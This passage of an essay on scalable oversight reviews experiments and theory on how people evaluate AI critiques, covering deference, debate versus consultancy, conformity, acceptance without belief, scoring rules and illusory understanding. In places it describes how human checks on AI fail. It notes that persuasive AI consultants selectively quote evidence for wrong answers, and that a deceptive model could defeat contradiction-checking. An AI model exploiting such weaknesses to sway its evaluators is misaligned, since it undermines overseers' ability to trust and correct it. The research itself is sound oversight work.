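McAleese and colleagues ran one experiment in which being persuaded by a wrong critique would have lowered the score. They collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, where one solution passed a set of tests and the other failed. Contractors saw critiques of both solutions and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, without running the code. The tests determined the correct answer, so it did not depend on whether anyone found the critiques convincing. The critiques did not significantly help the contractors.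 The researchers suspected that this was because the critic, an early version, could not spot the bugs in such hard problems, so the result is little evidence of how well people judge good critiques.

### Later studies

The largest of the later experiments still treated people's adoption of the AI's suggestions as a main result. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) studied peer reviews for ICLR, a major AI conference. An AI system commented on nearly 19,000 randomly selected reviews, pointing out vague criticisms, unprofessional remarks and questions that the submitted paper might already answer. Reviewers then revised 26.6% of these reviews, compared with 9.4% in a control group, and incorporated 12,222 suggestions.

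The researchers assigned the feedback at random, so the experiment shows that the feedback caused many of the revisions. Researchers who did not know which reviews had been revised also found the revised ones clearer and more informative. Still, the number of suggestions that reviewers adopted does not show how many were right. If the AI wrongly told a reviewer that the paper already answered an objection, and the reviewer deleted the objection, that would count as an adopted suggestion.

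Wrong critiques have remained hard to identify in deployment. Maja Trębacz, who had also worked on CriticGPT, built a code reviewer with colleagues at OpenAI. In a 2025 talk about it, she described hiring very experienced engineers to evaluate its comments. They found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when the code was not their own. Even with her own code, she had several times thought a comment was wrong, then found after an hour's work that it was right. Experts can therefore reject good critiques as well as endorse bad ones. Trębacz and colleagues also used comments that people had previously confirmed to measure how many known problems the reviewer could find. They acknowledged that this test cannot show whether new findings are correct.

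Other researchers have used tasks with known answers. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave 32 people multiple-choice questions in mathematics and English that were too hard for most of them. Working alone, they answered 44% of the mathematics questions and 34% of the English ones correctly. They did better after reading pairs of AI answers, critiques of those answers, or critiques of the critiques. The researchers also compared people's accuracy with that of the AI outputs they had just read, which is close to a critic-alone baseline. People were more accurate than those outputs in ten of twelve comparisons, and the differences ranged from 1.6 percentage points below the outputs to 8.6 points above.

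These differences are small, since a single question was worth about 1.6 points, but they suggest that people added something to what they read. Still, a person who chose the right option because two critiques agreed on it, or because one seemed more careful, would score the same as someone who had followed the mathematics.

The clearest advance has been to report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check the accuracy of AI-written sentences with help from an AI fact-checker. When the fact-checker labeled a sentence inaccurate and gave reasons, its output was much like a critique. The researchers focused on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker had low confidence. It was right about only 60% of these, so there were many wrong verdicts to study.

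Without help, people were right 71.3% of the time on sentences that the AI judged correctly and 61.5% of the time on those it judged wrongly. When they saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% on the sentences it judged correctly but fell significantly on those it judged wrongly, with no significant gain overall. When they saw only the search results and quotations that the AI had found, they scored 79.3% and 64.0%. They improved less on the sentences that the AI judged correctly, but without significant harm to their accuracy on the others.

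Counting how often people agreed with the AI would have favoured the version with reasons and verdicts, because people followed that version whether it was right or wrong. Once the raters had improved with practice, the evidence no longer helped them significantly, and the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate.

Shi and colleagues (2026) and Dong and colleagues (2026) also looked separately at the cases where the AI was wrong. This requires knowing when the AI is wrong, and *FindTheFlaws* (2025) argues that critique experiments need flawed solutions in which experts have confirmed the exact error.

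### The five evaluators in these experiments

These designs can show that people and critics together find more flaws or reach more correct verdicts. They would not distinguish between the five evaluators in the earlier example, who all agreed with the critique of `[[]] * n` but differed in how much they understood. With the button from the 2022 experiment, all five could adopt the critique and be counted as finding the intended flaw. In the 2024 joint reviews, all five could leave the comment in place and get credit for catching a planted bug. If a first contractor had called the code flawless, all five could lower that rating.

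Splitting the results by whether the AI was right would show some of the differences, since not all five evaluators would endorse the wrong complaint about `[0] * n`. But an evaluator who rejected it only because the code looked harmless would get the same mark as the one who understood the flaw.

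## Agreeing because the critic seems to know better

The second of the five evaluators who agreed with the critique of `[[]] * n` believed it but could say only that the critic had found a bug. This is deference, which means agreeing because the source seems to know better, without checking the reason. When people defer more, those who don't understand a flaw endorse a correct critique of it more often, so agreement is weaker evidence that an evaluator understood the flaw.

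An evaluator who cannot tell whether a critique is true, such as the warning about the discarded tag in the encryption program, may instead judge how likely the critic is to be right, which is easier. The critic's past record bears on that, and the comment's confident tone and technical vocabulary seem to as well. If the critic seems reliable enough, the evaluator adopts its verdict.

An evaluator who relies only on a critic's record of usually being right will endorse every critique, because each one is probably right. Discrimination between good and bad critiques is then zero. To do better, the evaluator needs a cue that differs between the two, as length did in the earlier example. Confidence and technical vocabulary are useful cues only if the critic shows less of them when it is wrong.

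### Obscurity that passes for depth

Technical language can mislead readers into mistaking obscurity for depth. Obscure writing normally counts against a writer, but Sperber (2010), in *The Guru Effect*, argued that readers of an intellectual "guru" often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". He explained this partly by trust. Readers who trust the author assume that a baffling passage has a meaning worth finding, and may blame themselves if they cannot find it.

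Someone who defers to a critic accepts a comment they can't follow because they think the critic is usually right. The guru effect goes a step further, because being unable to follow the comment makes the critic seem more expert.

Suppose a critic writes of `[0] * n`, "Sequence repetition aliases the integer elements, so in-place mutation will propagate across the list." The critic is wrongly claiming that changing one zero would change them all. A beginner could disprove this by trying it, but may not realise from the technical wording that they could test the claim.

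A large experiment supports part of this account. *Bullshit is deemed more credible if attributed to a scientist* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2022) describes a study of 10,000 people in 24 countries, who found profound-sounding but empty statements more credible when the researchers attributed them to a scientist than to a spiritual guru. So a respected source can lend credibility to words that contain nothing to check. Testing whether obscurity adds to the effect would require comparing clear and obscure versions of the same claim from the same source.

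Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argued in *Epistemic vigilance* that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, because relying on others would otherwise be too risky. An AI system that is usually right and knows more than the person judging it is a hard case for these mechanisms.

### Following a model that is usually right

Two experiments in *Confirmation bias* examined that case. In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, for as long as they liked, but could not look anything up. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right, and suggested ways to cross-examine it. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of each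 person's four.

Before talking to the model, people were right 55% of the time, which is little better than guessing. Afterwards they were right 71% of the time, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. The probability people assigned to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81.

Each person had one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of the 192 (37.5%) answered it correctly. The overall score of 71% implies that people were right on about 82% of the questions that the model got right. They could therefore tell its good answers from its bad ones to some extent, but not well enough to match the 75% they would have scored by following it every time.

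Even the 72 successes include some deference. In 20 of them, the model had given the wrong answer when the researchers tested it beforehand but argued for the correct one during the conversation, so a person could be right just by agreeing. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning. The researchers doubted that looking for contradictions would work against a more capable model that was consistently wrong or deliberately deceptive.

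Half the participants read AI-written arguments for both options before the conversation. They moved less towards the model's answer than the others, and were right more often when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

The second experiment gave people more time and let them check the answers. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects. For each question, participants first estimated the probability that each option was correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and gave a second estimate. They gave a third after about 20 minutes of online research without AI chatbots. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to look into.

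The participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Confidence in the model's answer rose when people read it and again after they did their research, even when the answer was wrong. The same happened in a second wave of the experiment, where participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The research had some value, since people ended up moving less towards wrong answers than towards right ones. But ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 of the others. Ten people are too few to settle much, but their results give no sign that the model's answers helped.

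Participants' written explanations suggest that some went wrong because they accepted AI answers they could not refute. One person who grew more confident in a wrong answer reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another, who could not follow the legal material, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

The first of these people had a weak reason. Finding no problems supports an answer only to the extent that the search would have found a problem if there were one. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that 20 minutes of research finds evidence against it in 5% of cases when the answer is right and 30% when it is wrong. Finding nothing should then raise the probability from 75% to only 80%, while finding something should lower it to 33%. Over many wrong answers, 70% of searches would find nothing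 and 30% would find something. The average confidence of a person who weighed this evidence correctly would therefore fall from 75% to about 66%, whereas the participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose.

The researchers suggested that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. But a wrong critique can easily contain true claims. An evaluator who looks up the complaint about `[0] * n` can confirm its true first half, about repeated references. If they stop there, they will trust the false half more.

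### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Earlier results were more encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model did alone. They suggested that tactics such as cross-examining the model had helped.

The reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* points to a simpler explanation for some of the gain, which is that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions that test factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. In a repeat with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

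A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can outscore both the model and themselves working alone, without evaluating any of the model's answers. Suppose the person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and would score 47.5% alone by guessing the rest. The model is right 60% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. Copying the model on the other 70% gives the pair a score of 30% + 42% = 72%. If the model is right 95% of the time, the pair scores 96.5%, only 1.5 points more than the model alone. The gain disappears if the model already correctly answers every question the person knows.

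However, message counts are indirect evidence. People probably ask more about harder questions, so conversations that ended in wrong answers might have been longer even if everyone had checked the model carefully. The strategy also doesn't explain the gain on the experiment's other task, which asked about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. Few people could have known those answers in advance, and the researchers found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on that task.

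### One persuasive adviser or two

An evaluator who cannot check a reason can also be swayed by whoever argues best. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story they had not read. In the consultancy condition, a single AI adviser with access to the story argued for one answer, which was correct half the time. In the debate condition, two AI systems argued for opposite answers. In both, software checked whether quotations came from the story. People were right 78% of the time with consultancy and 88% with debate, compared with 60% when they saw no arguments.

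Consultancy directly measures how well a judge can tell right advisers from wrong ones. Because half of the advisers are wrong, a judge's accuracy is ½ + (*H* − *F*)/2, where *H* and *F* are the rates at which the judge agrees with right and wrong advisers. An accuracy of 78% therefore means that *H* − *F* was about 0.56. A judge who agreed with every adviser would score 50%.

The researchers then made the advisers more persuasive, mainly by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that an AI system rated most convincing. Judges agreed more often with the more persuasive consultants but became less accurate, because the increase in agreement was larger for consultants arguing for wrong answers. More persuasive debaters, by contrast, made judges more accurate. The judge in these experiments was an AI model. There is less evidence from people, but it is consistent with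 these results. When Khan and colleagues used two weaker models as consultants, people's accuracy depended less on whether the consultant was arguing for the right answer.

Gullibility was a minor cause of people's mistakes. Khan and colleagues read every wrong judgement and found that in 14% of those made with a consultant, the judge had agreed with the consultant without plausible evidence. In 74%, the judge had failed to draw out the evidence that mattered. Consultants arguing for a wrong answer often quoted real passages that seemed to support it and avoided those that would have shown it was wrong. A judge who cannot read the story has no good way to tell whether a consultant is hiding contrary evidence or there is none.

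All of these experiments tested answers and the arguments for them, whereas a critique is an objection to a piece of work that the evaluator can usually see. That should make a critique easier to check, at least for someone who knows the subject. Someone who has never programmed can't check an objection to `[[]] * n` by reading the code, so they still have to take the critic's word for it.

The advantage of debate also depends on what it is compared with. Blindly agreeing with an adviser works poorly if the adviser is wrong half the time, but it scores 75% with a model like those in *Confirmation bias*. The paper's researchers knew of no published test in which an oversight method had helped human judges do better than they did with plain advice from a leading model that chose its own answer.

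### Which kinds of help increase over-reliance

How an AI system presents its help affects how much people defer to it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, warned that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer, which would make the human check pointless.

Jain and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, compared people's accuracy with each of nine versions of their AI fact-checker to their accuracy without help. The loss of accuracy described earlier, on sentences the AI had misjudged, was significant only when people saw the AI's verdict together with either its reasoning or its confidence. Accuracy was somewhat lower with a verdict alone, or with reasoning but no verdict, though neither drop was significant. An AI critique normally combines a verdict with reasoning, so it is one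 of the riskier forms of help.

Warnings were not enough to prevent this. The interface warned people that the AI's rating could be wrong, and the confidence it showed was low because the AI was unsure about these sentences. Adding this confidence to the verdict still led people to make more mistakes.

Showing two opposing arguments, as in a debate, avoided the harm but did not help people on the sentences the AI had judged correctly. Jain and colleagues thought people might have ignored the arguments.

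People can agree with a wrong AI system without deferring to it. In the second kind of help that Shi and colleagues tested, people saw up to three possible answers from an AI model, each with a short justification. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence, so people could not tell which answer it had ranked first. When that answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in one dataset and 16% in another, which is worse than picking at random. Since they could not see the ranking, the wrong answer or its justification must have appealed to them for much the same reasons that led the model to rank it first.

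### When deference is reasonable

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) makes a serious case that deferring to experts is rational. Everyone believes many things without having evidence of their own, because nobody has the time or ability to collect it all. If an expert knows more about a subject than you do, trusting the expert is a better bet than working everything out yourself. In the first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, people who questioned the model and made up their own minds did worse than the model alone, which supports Hardwig's argument.

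A standard objection is that recognising a reliable expert may itself take expertise. One reply is that a layperson who cannot follow the expert's reasons can still look for evidence about whom to trust. For example, an evaluator who knows no Python could check how often the critic's past complaints were correct.

Sometimes an evaluator can also confirm a flaw without either understanding it or taking the critic's word for it. In Python, `assert` stops the program with an error if the statement after it is false:

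```python
rows = [[]] * 3
rows[0].append(7)
assert rows == [[7], [], []]    # stops with an error
```

The last line requires that adding 7 to the first list leave the other two empty. An evaluator who knows the program needs this can run the test, see it fail and conclude that the code is faulty without knowing what a reference is. The failed test is better evidence than the critic's reputation because it comes from the program itself, but it shows only that something is wrong, not why.

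The evaluator still has to know that the test checks for the right thing. Suppose the critic supports its false complaint about `[0] * 3` with this one:

```python
numbers = [0] * 3
assert numbers[0] is not numbers[1]    # also stops with an error
```

This test requires the first two entries to be separate objects. It fails because they are the same zero, but sharing a zero does no harm. An evaluator who treats every failing test as proof would endorse a wrong critique. One safeguard is to run each test on the proposed correction as well. The first test passes if the program builds its lists with `[[] for _ in range(3)]`. The second still fails with `[0 for _ in range(3)]`, because standard Python reuses the same zero there too. Without a check like this, an evaluator who runs the critic's test is still deferring to the critic about what the code should do.

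Many flaws have no such test. No program can establish that a summary has misrepresented a story's setting, so an evaluator who cannot check the text has to rely on the critic. Hardwig's defence then requires good evidence that the critic is reliable, and agreement from people who were deferring to the critic is not such evidence.

Suppose that 80% of evaluators endorse whatever the critic writes, while the other 20% judge every critique correctly. A critic that is right 70% of the time will be endorsed 94% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time will be endorsed 98% of the time. If everyone defers, both critics will always be endorsed. A new evaluator who mistakes the 94% for the critic's accuracy will think that deferring is justified, and by deferring will raise the endorsement rate further. Sperber described a similar process among readers of gurus, in which admiration can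 reinforce itself as it spreads.

An AI critic could set off the same process. In the 2022 experiment with summaries, the model learned to score critiques for helpfulness from contractors' verdicts, so its scores could guide an evaluator to good critiques only to the extent that those contractors could recognise them.

Better evidence has to come from cases where someone knows the answer independently, such as planted flaws, sham critiques, or complaints that later testing confirmed or refuted. Those cases also need to resemble the one at hand. The fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built was right about 87.7% of all the sentences in their test set. On the low-confidence sentences described earlier, however, it did worse than individuals working without help, who were right about 69.3% of them. Someone who deferred on those sentences because of the AI's overall record would have made more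 mistakes than someone who ignored the AI.

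## Accepting a critique without believing it

An evaluator who defers to a critic at least believes the critique is right, but people can also click "agree" without believing it. A programmer might think the complaint about `[[]] * n` is probably mistaken and still mark it valid, because changing the line takes less time than arguing about it.

### Belief and acceptance

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen drew this distinction in work published in 1989 and 1992. For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true when one thinks about it. To accept something is to choose to use it as a premise in reasoning. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, quotes Cohen's description of acceptance as "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p". A lawyer who believes from the evidence that her client is guilty can still accept his innocence while she tries the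 case. She bases her arguments in court on his innocence but stops assuming it when she has brunch with friends.

People cannot simply decide to believe something, but they can decide to accept it. Cohen also held that belief comes in degrees, from an inkling to certainty, whereas acceptance is all or nothing. A form with two buttons therefore suits acceptance better than belief, because an evaluator who thinks a flaw is 40% likely to be real cannot record that estimate.

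Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that practical pressures can make it reasonable for someone to accept a claim in one context that they would not accept in another. He distinguished this acceptance from merely supposing that a claim is true or pretending that it is.

In code review, an evaluator can reasonably accept a critique that they think is probably wrong. Suppose fixing a suspected flaw takes half an hour, and leaving a real one in place adds ten hours of later work. An evaluator who thinks the flaw is 40% likely to be real expects to lose four hours by ignoring the critique, so they should make the fix. The fix is worthwhile at any probability above 5%. It would therefore be a mistake to count the evaluator's acceptance as a judgement that the flaw was real.

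Some philosophers doubt that belief and acceptance can be cleanly separated. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* compares believing something to having a personality trait. Someone is hot-tempered if they fit a pattern of dispositions, such as getting angry at small provocations, and someone believes a claim if they fit the pattern for that belief. If that pattern includes reasoning and acting as though the claim were true, someone who accepts a claim thoroughly already has much of what belief consists of. Soter defends the distinction but grants that a completely successful accepter could reason and act exactly as a believer does. Unlike the believer, the accepter has to keep noticing where their real belief would lead them and hold it back, which takes effort and is likely to fail when they are distracted. Paglieri's *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition* argues that Bratman's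 kind of acceptance is only a combination of simpler elements, and that the word is useful merely as shorthand.

These objections are strongest when a person acts on a claim consistently and for a long time, but a click is one act in one setting. The programmer who marked the complaint valid may write `[[]] * n` in another program an hour later, still thinking it is harmless. In that case, the click was weak evidence of what the programmer believed, whichever theory of belief is correct.

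### Going along with a wrong majority

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) provides the best-known evidence that people will publicly endorse something they think is false. Each participant, a male college student, joined a group for what seemed to be an eyesight test. In each of 18 rounds, the group saw a line and said aloud, one after another, which of three other lines was the same length. The participant answered second to last. All the others were working with the experimenter, and in 12 of the rounds they gave the same wrong answer, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches.

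The comparisons were easy. In the 12 important rounds, 37 students who judged the lines individually and wrote down their answers were wrong 0.7% of the time. The 123 participants who faced a wrong majority in those rounds were wrong 36.8% of the time, but they made only three errors in 738 answers when the majority was right. The wrong majority worked much like a sham critique, because Asch knew that anyone who agreed with it was wrong.

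Twenty-nine participants never made an error, while six made one in all 12 rounds. All but those six (117 participants, or 95%) defied the majority at least once, and nearly two-thirds of all answers were correct. Accounts of the experiment often leave out how many participants resisted. The Psychologist reported an assessment of 20 textbooks in which 16 mentioned the share of participants who went along at least once and none mentioned the 95%.

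Asch interviewed the participants straight afterwards, and their explanations show how little an answer can reveal about what a person thinks. Some who went along gave a reason close to deference. They had decided that the group must be right, even though the lines still looked different to them. One described himself as "Visually sure I was right, judged that I certainly was wrong." Others thought the group was wrong but gave its answer anyway because they did not want to seem peculiar. A very few insisted that they had always reported what they saw, and Asch thought they were sincere. He regarded these categories as provisional and did not count how many people fell into each.

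Disagreement did not reliably show what participants believed either. Some became convinced that the majority was right but kept giving their own answers because they thought their task was to report what they saw. Similarly, an evaluator could reject a critique while suspecting that the critic is right.

In a variation with 14 participants, the majority still spoke aloud but the participant wrote his answers down, and errors fell to 12.5%. Even the written answers were not fully private, since all but one participant assumed the experimenter would compare them with the group's.

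Asch's percentages do not carry over to AI critiques. An evaluator working alone has no classmates to contradict, which should make it easier to disagree. But Asch's participants could see the right answer, while an evaluator who does not know the subject knows much less that could count against the critic's claim.

### Public agreement and private opinion

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman studied whether influence lasts once nobody is watching. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006), he looked back on an early experiment in which seventh-grade pupils heard an argument about comic books that went against their own views, then wrote essays giving their opinions. One group had strong encouragement to support the speaker, including an attractive and certain reward, while another had much more freedom. The pupils with the reward supported the speaker more often in their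 essays, but the freer group's opinions had changed more on a later questionnaire.

Kelman went on to distinguish three processes of influence. In compliance, a person goes along to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In internalisation, a person adopts a view because it fits their own values. In identification, a person adopts a view to maintain a relationship that matters to their sense of who they are.

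He tested the differences in *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (Kelman, 1958). Black first-year college students heard one of four recorded interviews about the US Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The researchers presented one speaker as having power over things the students wanted, another as attractive, another as credible, and a fourth as none of these. The students then reported their opinions in three questionnaires, which differed in whether the speaker could see their answers and whether the speaker was still prominent in their minds.

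Students who had heard the powerful speaker showed a change of opinion only when that speaker could observe them. Students who had heard the attractive speaker showed a change only when they had the speaker in mind. Students who had heard the credible speaker showed a change whether or not the speaker could observe them or was on their minds.

A company could adapt Kelman's method to check its review process by asking evaluators about the same critiques again, anonymously and away from the review form. If fewer agree, some of the original agreement was probably compliance. If just as many agree, that suggests they believe the critiques, but not that they understand them. In Kelman's experiment, a source's credibility was enough to produce an opinion that lasted in private, and an evaluator can find a critic credible without following its reasons.

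### Believing a half-understood sentence

Between accepting a critique and believing it with understanding, a person can sincerely hold that a sentence is true but only partly grasp it. *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* (Sperber, 1997) describes how this is possible. People use an intuitive belief, such as the belief that there are leaves under a tree, freely in reasoning without thinking about where it came from. A reflective belief comes with a reason for holding it true, which may be an argument or only that a trusted person said so.

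Sperber imagines a girl, Lisa, whose science teacher says that there are millions of suns. Lisa has only known "the Sun" as the name of one object. She trusts her teacher, so she believes that there are millions of "suns", whatever the teacher means by that. She will repeat and defend the sentence, and she can draw a few conclusions from it, such as that there are many suns. But she doesn't yet have the concept she needs to understand the claim.

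Sperber argues that Lisa can store the fact that her teacher made the claim, together with her trust in the teacher. Her trust does not let her store the claim itself as a fact, because she has no way to represent the full claim on its own.

An evaluator who knows no Python could be in Lisa's position after reading that "all lists will be mutated". The evaluator believes that something called mutation will happen to all the lists, and that this is bad. They can conclude that somebody should change the line, but not that the program will print `[[7], [7], [7]]`, because they do not know what mutation does. They sincerely agree with the critique, so they would agree again in an anonymous second questionnaire.

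A reflective belief can be well understood. Sperber counts scientists' beliefs about their own theories as reflective, because they rest on arguments that take deliberate thought. He also describes a student who believes a theorem because her teacher vouches for it, and later comes to understand the proof. She then holds the same belief for a different reason. An evaluator can likewise trust a critique at first and later work out why it is right, but a form that records only "valid" will have the same entry before and after.

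### Reasons to click "valid"

Neither Asch nor Kelman studied review forms, so what follows applies their ideas and is not a measured result. A form might let an evaluator mark a critique "valid" with one click but require a written explanation to mark it "invalid".

Suppose explaining an "invalid" verdict takes three minutes, and the evaluator values being right at five minutes of their time. Let *b* be the probability they assign to the flaw being real. Clicking "valid" is then worth 5*b* minutes on average, and clicking "invalid" is worth 5(1 − *b*) − 3, so "valid" is the better choice whenever *b* is above 0.2. An evaluator who thinks the flaw is only 40% likely to be real expects to gain two minutes by clicking "valid" and nothing by clicking "invalid".

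More generally, if a right verdict is worth *v* and an objection costs *c*, the evaluator does better to endorse every critique for which

*b* > (1 − *c*/*v*) / 2

When the effort of objecting is at least as great as the benefit of a right verdict, an evaluator has reason to accept any critique that has any chance of being right. Requiring an explanation for accepting as well as objecting would remove this imbalance, although people can write an explanation for a critique they doubt.

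The instructions may also push evaluators towards agreement. If they describe the critic as highly accurate, some evaluators will raise their estimate of *b*, which is a real change in belief. Others will learn only which answer the company wants. One of Asch's participants said he followed the group partly because he "didn't want to foul up your statistics". An evaluator who thinks the goal is a high endorsement rate could reason the same way.

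Deadlines are closer to the practical pressures Bratman describes. If a task cannot close until every critique has a verdict, an evaluator who doubts a critique may proceed as though it were right so that work can continue. This need not be careless or dishonest, but the form has no way to record the evaluator's doubts.

Asking evaluators later whether they agreed may not reveal whether they did. Asch asked 58 participants how many times they had given the others' answer instead of their own first choice. Apart from those who had stayed independent, only two gave the correct number. The rest underestimated, and the average gap between the real and remembered numbers was four. Asch thought most of them were unwilling to admit how often they had gone along with the others.

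### Rewarding an honest probability

A better way to find out what evaluators believe is to ask for a probability and pay them by a rule that makes honesty the best policy. Suppose an evaluator reports a probability *q* that the flaw is real. Let *x* be 1 if it is real and 0 if it is not. Under the quadratic rule, also called the Brier rule, the evaluator earns

1 − (*q* − *x*)²

An evaluator whose real belief is *b* expects to earn 1 − (*q* − 1)² with probability *b* and 1 − *q*² with probability 1 − *b*. Adding these together and rearranging gives

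expected score = 1 − *b*(1 − *b*) − (*q* − *b*)²

The evaluator controls only *q*, which appears only in the last term. That term subtracts a positive amount unless *q* equals *b*, so the evaluator does best by reporting exactly what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule "strictly proper" when only the honest forecast gives the highest expected score.

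Here is what an evaluator who thinks the flaw is 40% likely would earn from several reports:

| Reported probability | Score if the flaw is real | Score if it is not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |

The evaluator may already have clicked "agree" on the form, for any of the reasons above, while believing the critique is only 40% likely to be correct. Reporting a probability of 1 to match that click would give an expected score of only 0.40, while reporting 0.4 would give 0.76. If the evaluator clicked "agree" but reports 0.4, that is evidence that they accepted the critique without believing it.

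The squared term is essential. If the evaluator instead earned 1 minus the plain distance between *q* and *x*, the expected score at a belief of 40% would be 0.6 − 0.2*q*. The best report would then be 0, so the evaluator would have a reason to hide their uncertainty.

The quadratic rule has its own weaknesses. An evaluator who believes the probability is 0.4 but reports 0.5 lowers their expected score by only 0.01, or ten cents if a full score pays $10, so evaluators have little reason to be precise. A report of 0.5 also earns 0.75 whether or not the flaw is real, which may tempt risk-averse evaluators. Evaluators who want to look consistent may stick to their earlier verdict even if this lowers their expected score, so it would be wise to collect the probabilities separately and keep them from managers. The rule also requires someone to know whether the flaw is real, so it works best with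 planted flaws and sham critiques.

Even an honest probability shows only how strongly the evaluator believes the critique. Suppose a critic is right 90% of the time, and an evaluator who knows this reports 0.9 for every critique without reading any of them. Those reports are honest, and each has an expected score of 0.91. On the critique of `[[]] * n`, an evaluator who trusts the critic completely and one who can explain the shared list might both report 0.95. If the flaw is real, both score 0.9975.

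## When a critique feels understood but is not

Some evaluators believe a critique and wrongly think they know why it is right. Asking them for an honest probability or giving them an anonymous second questionnaire will not expose this mistake, because they are already reporting what they think.

The critique of `[[]] * n` is short and uses familiar words, so an evaluator may feel they understand it. They have no reason to suspect otherwise until a colleague asks what `rows[0] = [7]` does and they answer, wrongly, that it changes all three lists.

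### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overrate how well they understand everyday mechanisms, an error they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and then rated their understanding again.

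The cognitive scientist Steven Sloman told Cook in *You Do Not Think Alone* that people's first ratings of their own understanding averaged around the middle of the scale, and that the ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence does not fully explain the effect.

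*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) adapted the procedure to explanations of an AI system's behaviour. The system predicted whether borrowers on a fictional lending site would miss a payment, and coloured each fact about a borrower by how much it raised or lowered the prediction. Forty people took part with a moderator present, and 107 took part alone online. They rated their understanding of the system after each stage.

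| Stage just completed | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| Saw predictions without explanations | not included | 4.33 |
| Explored the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Wrote down how the system worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicted the system's output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Saw how many predictions were right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

With a moderator present, people's ratings of their own understanding fell by 0.65 of a point when they wrote their explanations. Online participants' ratings barely changed when they wrote theirs, but fell by about a point after they saw their test results, ending lower than before they had seen any explanations. A disappointing score might lower anyone's self-rating, but the lower ratings were also more realistic. Online participants answered an average of 2.66 of the eight test questions correctly, and guessing would have given 1.86.

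The online participants spent about seven minutes writing, while those with a moderator spent about eleven. An evaluator working alone through a queue of critiques is probably more like the online participants. They could write something about a flaw without noticing what is missing.

Researchers have suggested several causes of the illusion, and two fit critiques well. One is that people who can name the parts of a system tend to assume they know how the parts work together. The critique of `[[]] * n` supplies names such as "references" and "mutated", which an evaluator can repeat without knowing what either does. The other is that people find it hard to imagine what a complete explanation would contain, so they may not know what theirs is missing. A missing fact, such as the name of a country's capital, is easier to identify.

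*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works. A programmer who has learned to replace `[[]] * n` with `[[] for _ in range(n)]` can fix this bug every time, and could easily mistake this for understanding the bug.

At least part of the drop in ratings may be a general loss of confidence, although the usual account is that explaining something exposes gaps in what one knows about it. In three studies in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who explained one thing, such as a zipper, then reported knowing less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. So a fall in an evaluator's self-rating after they try to explain a critique is only weak evidence that they don't fully understand that particular flaw.

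### Feeling informed because someone else is

People also feel they understand something better when they learn that other people understand it. Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested this in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016). They invented natural phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock, and described them briefly. They told some participants that scientists understood the phenomenon and others that scientists did not. Nobody was told how it worked, so any difference in how well people thought they understood it had to come from what they believed about the scientists.

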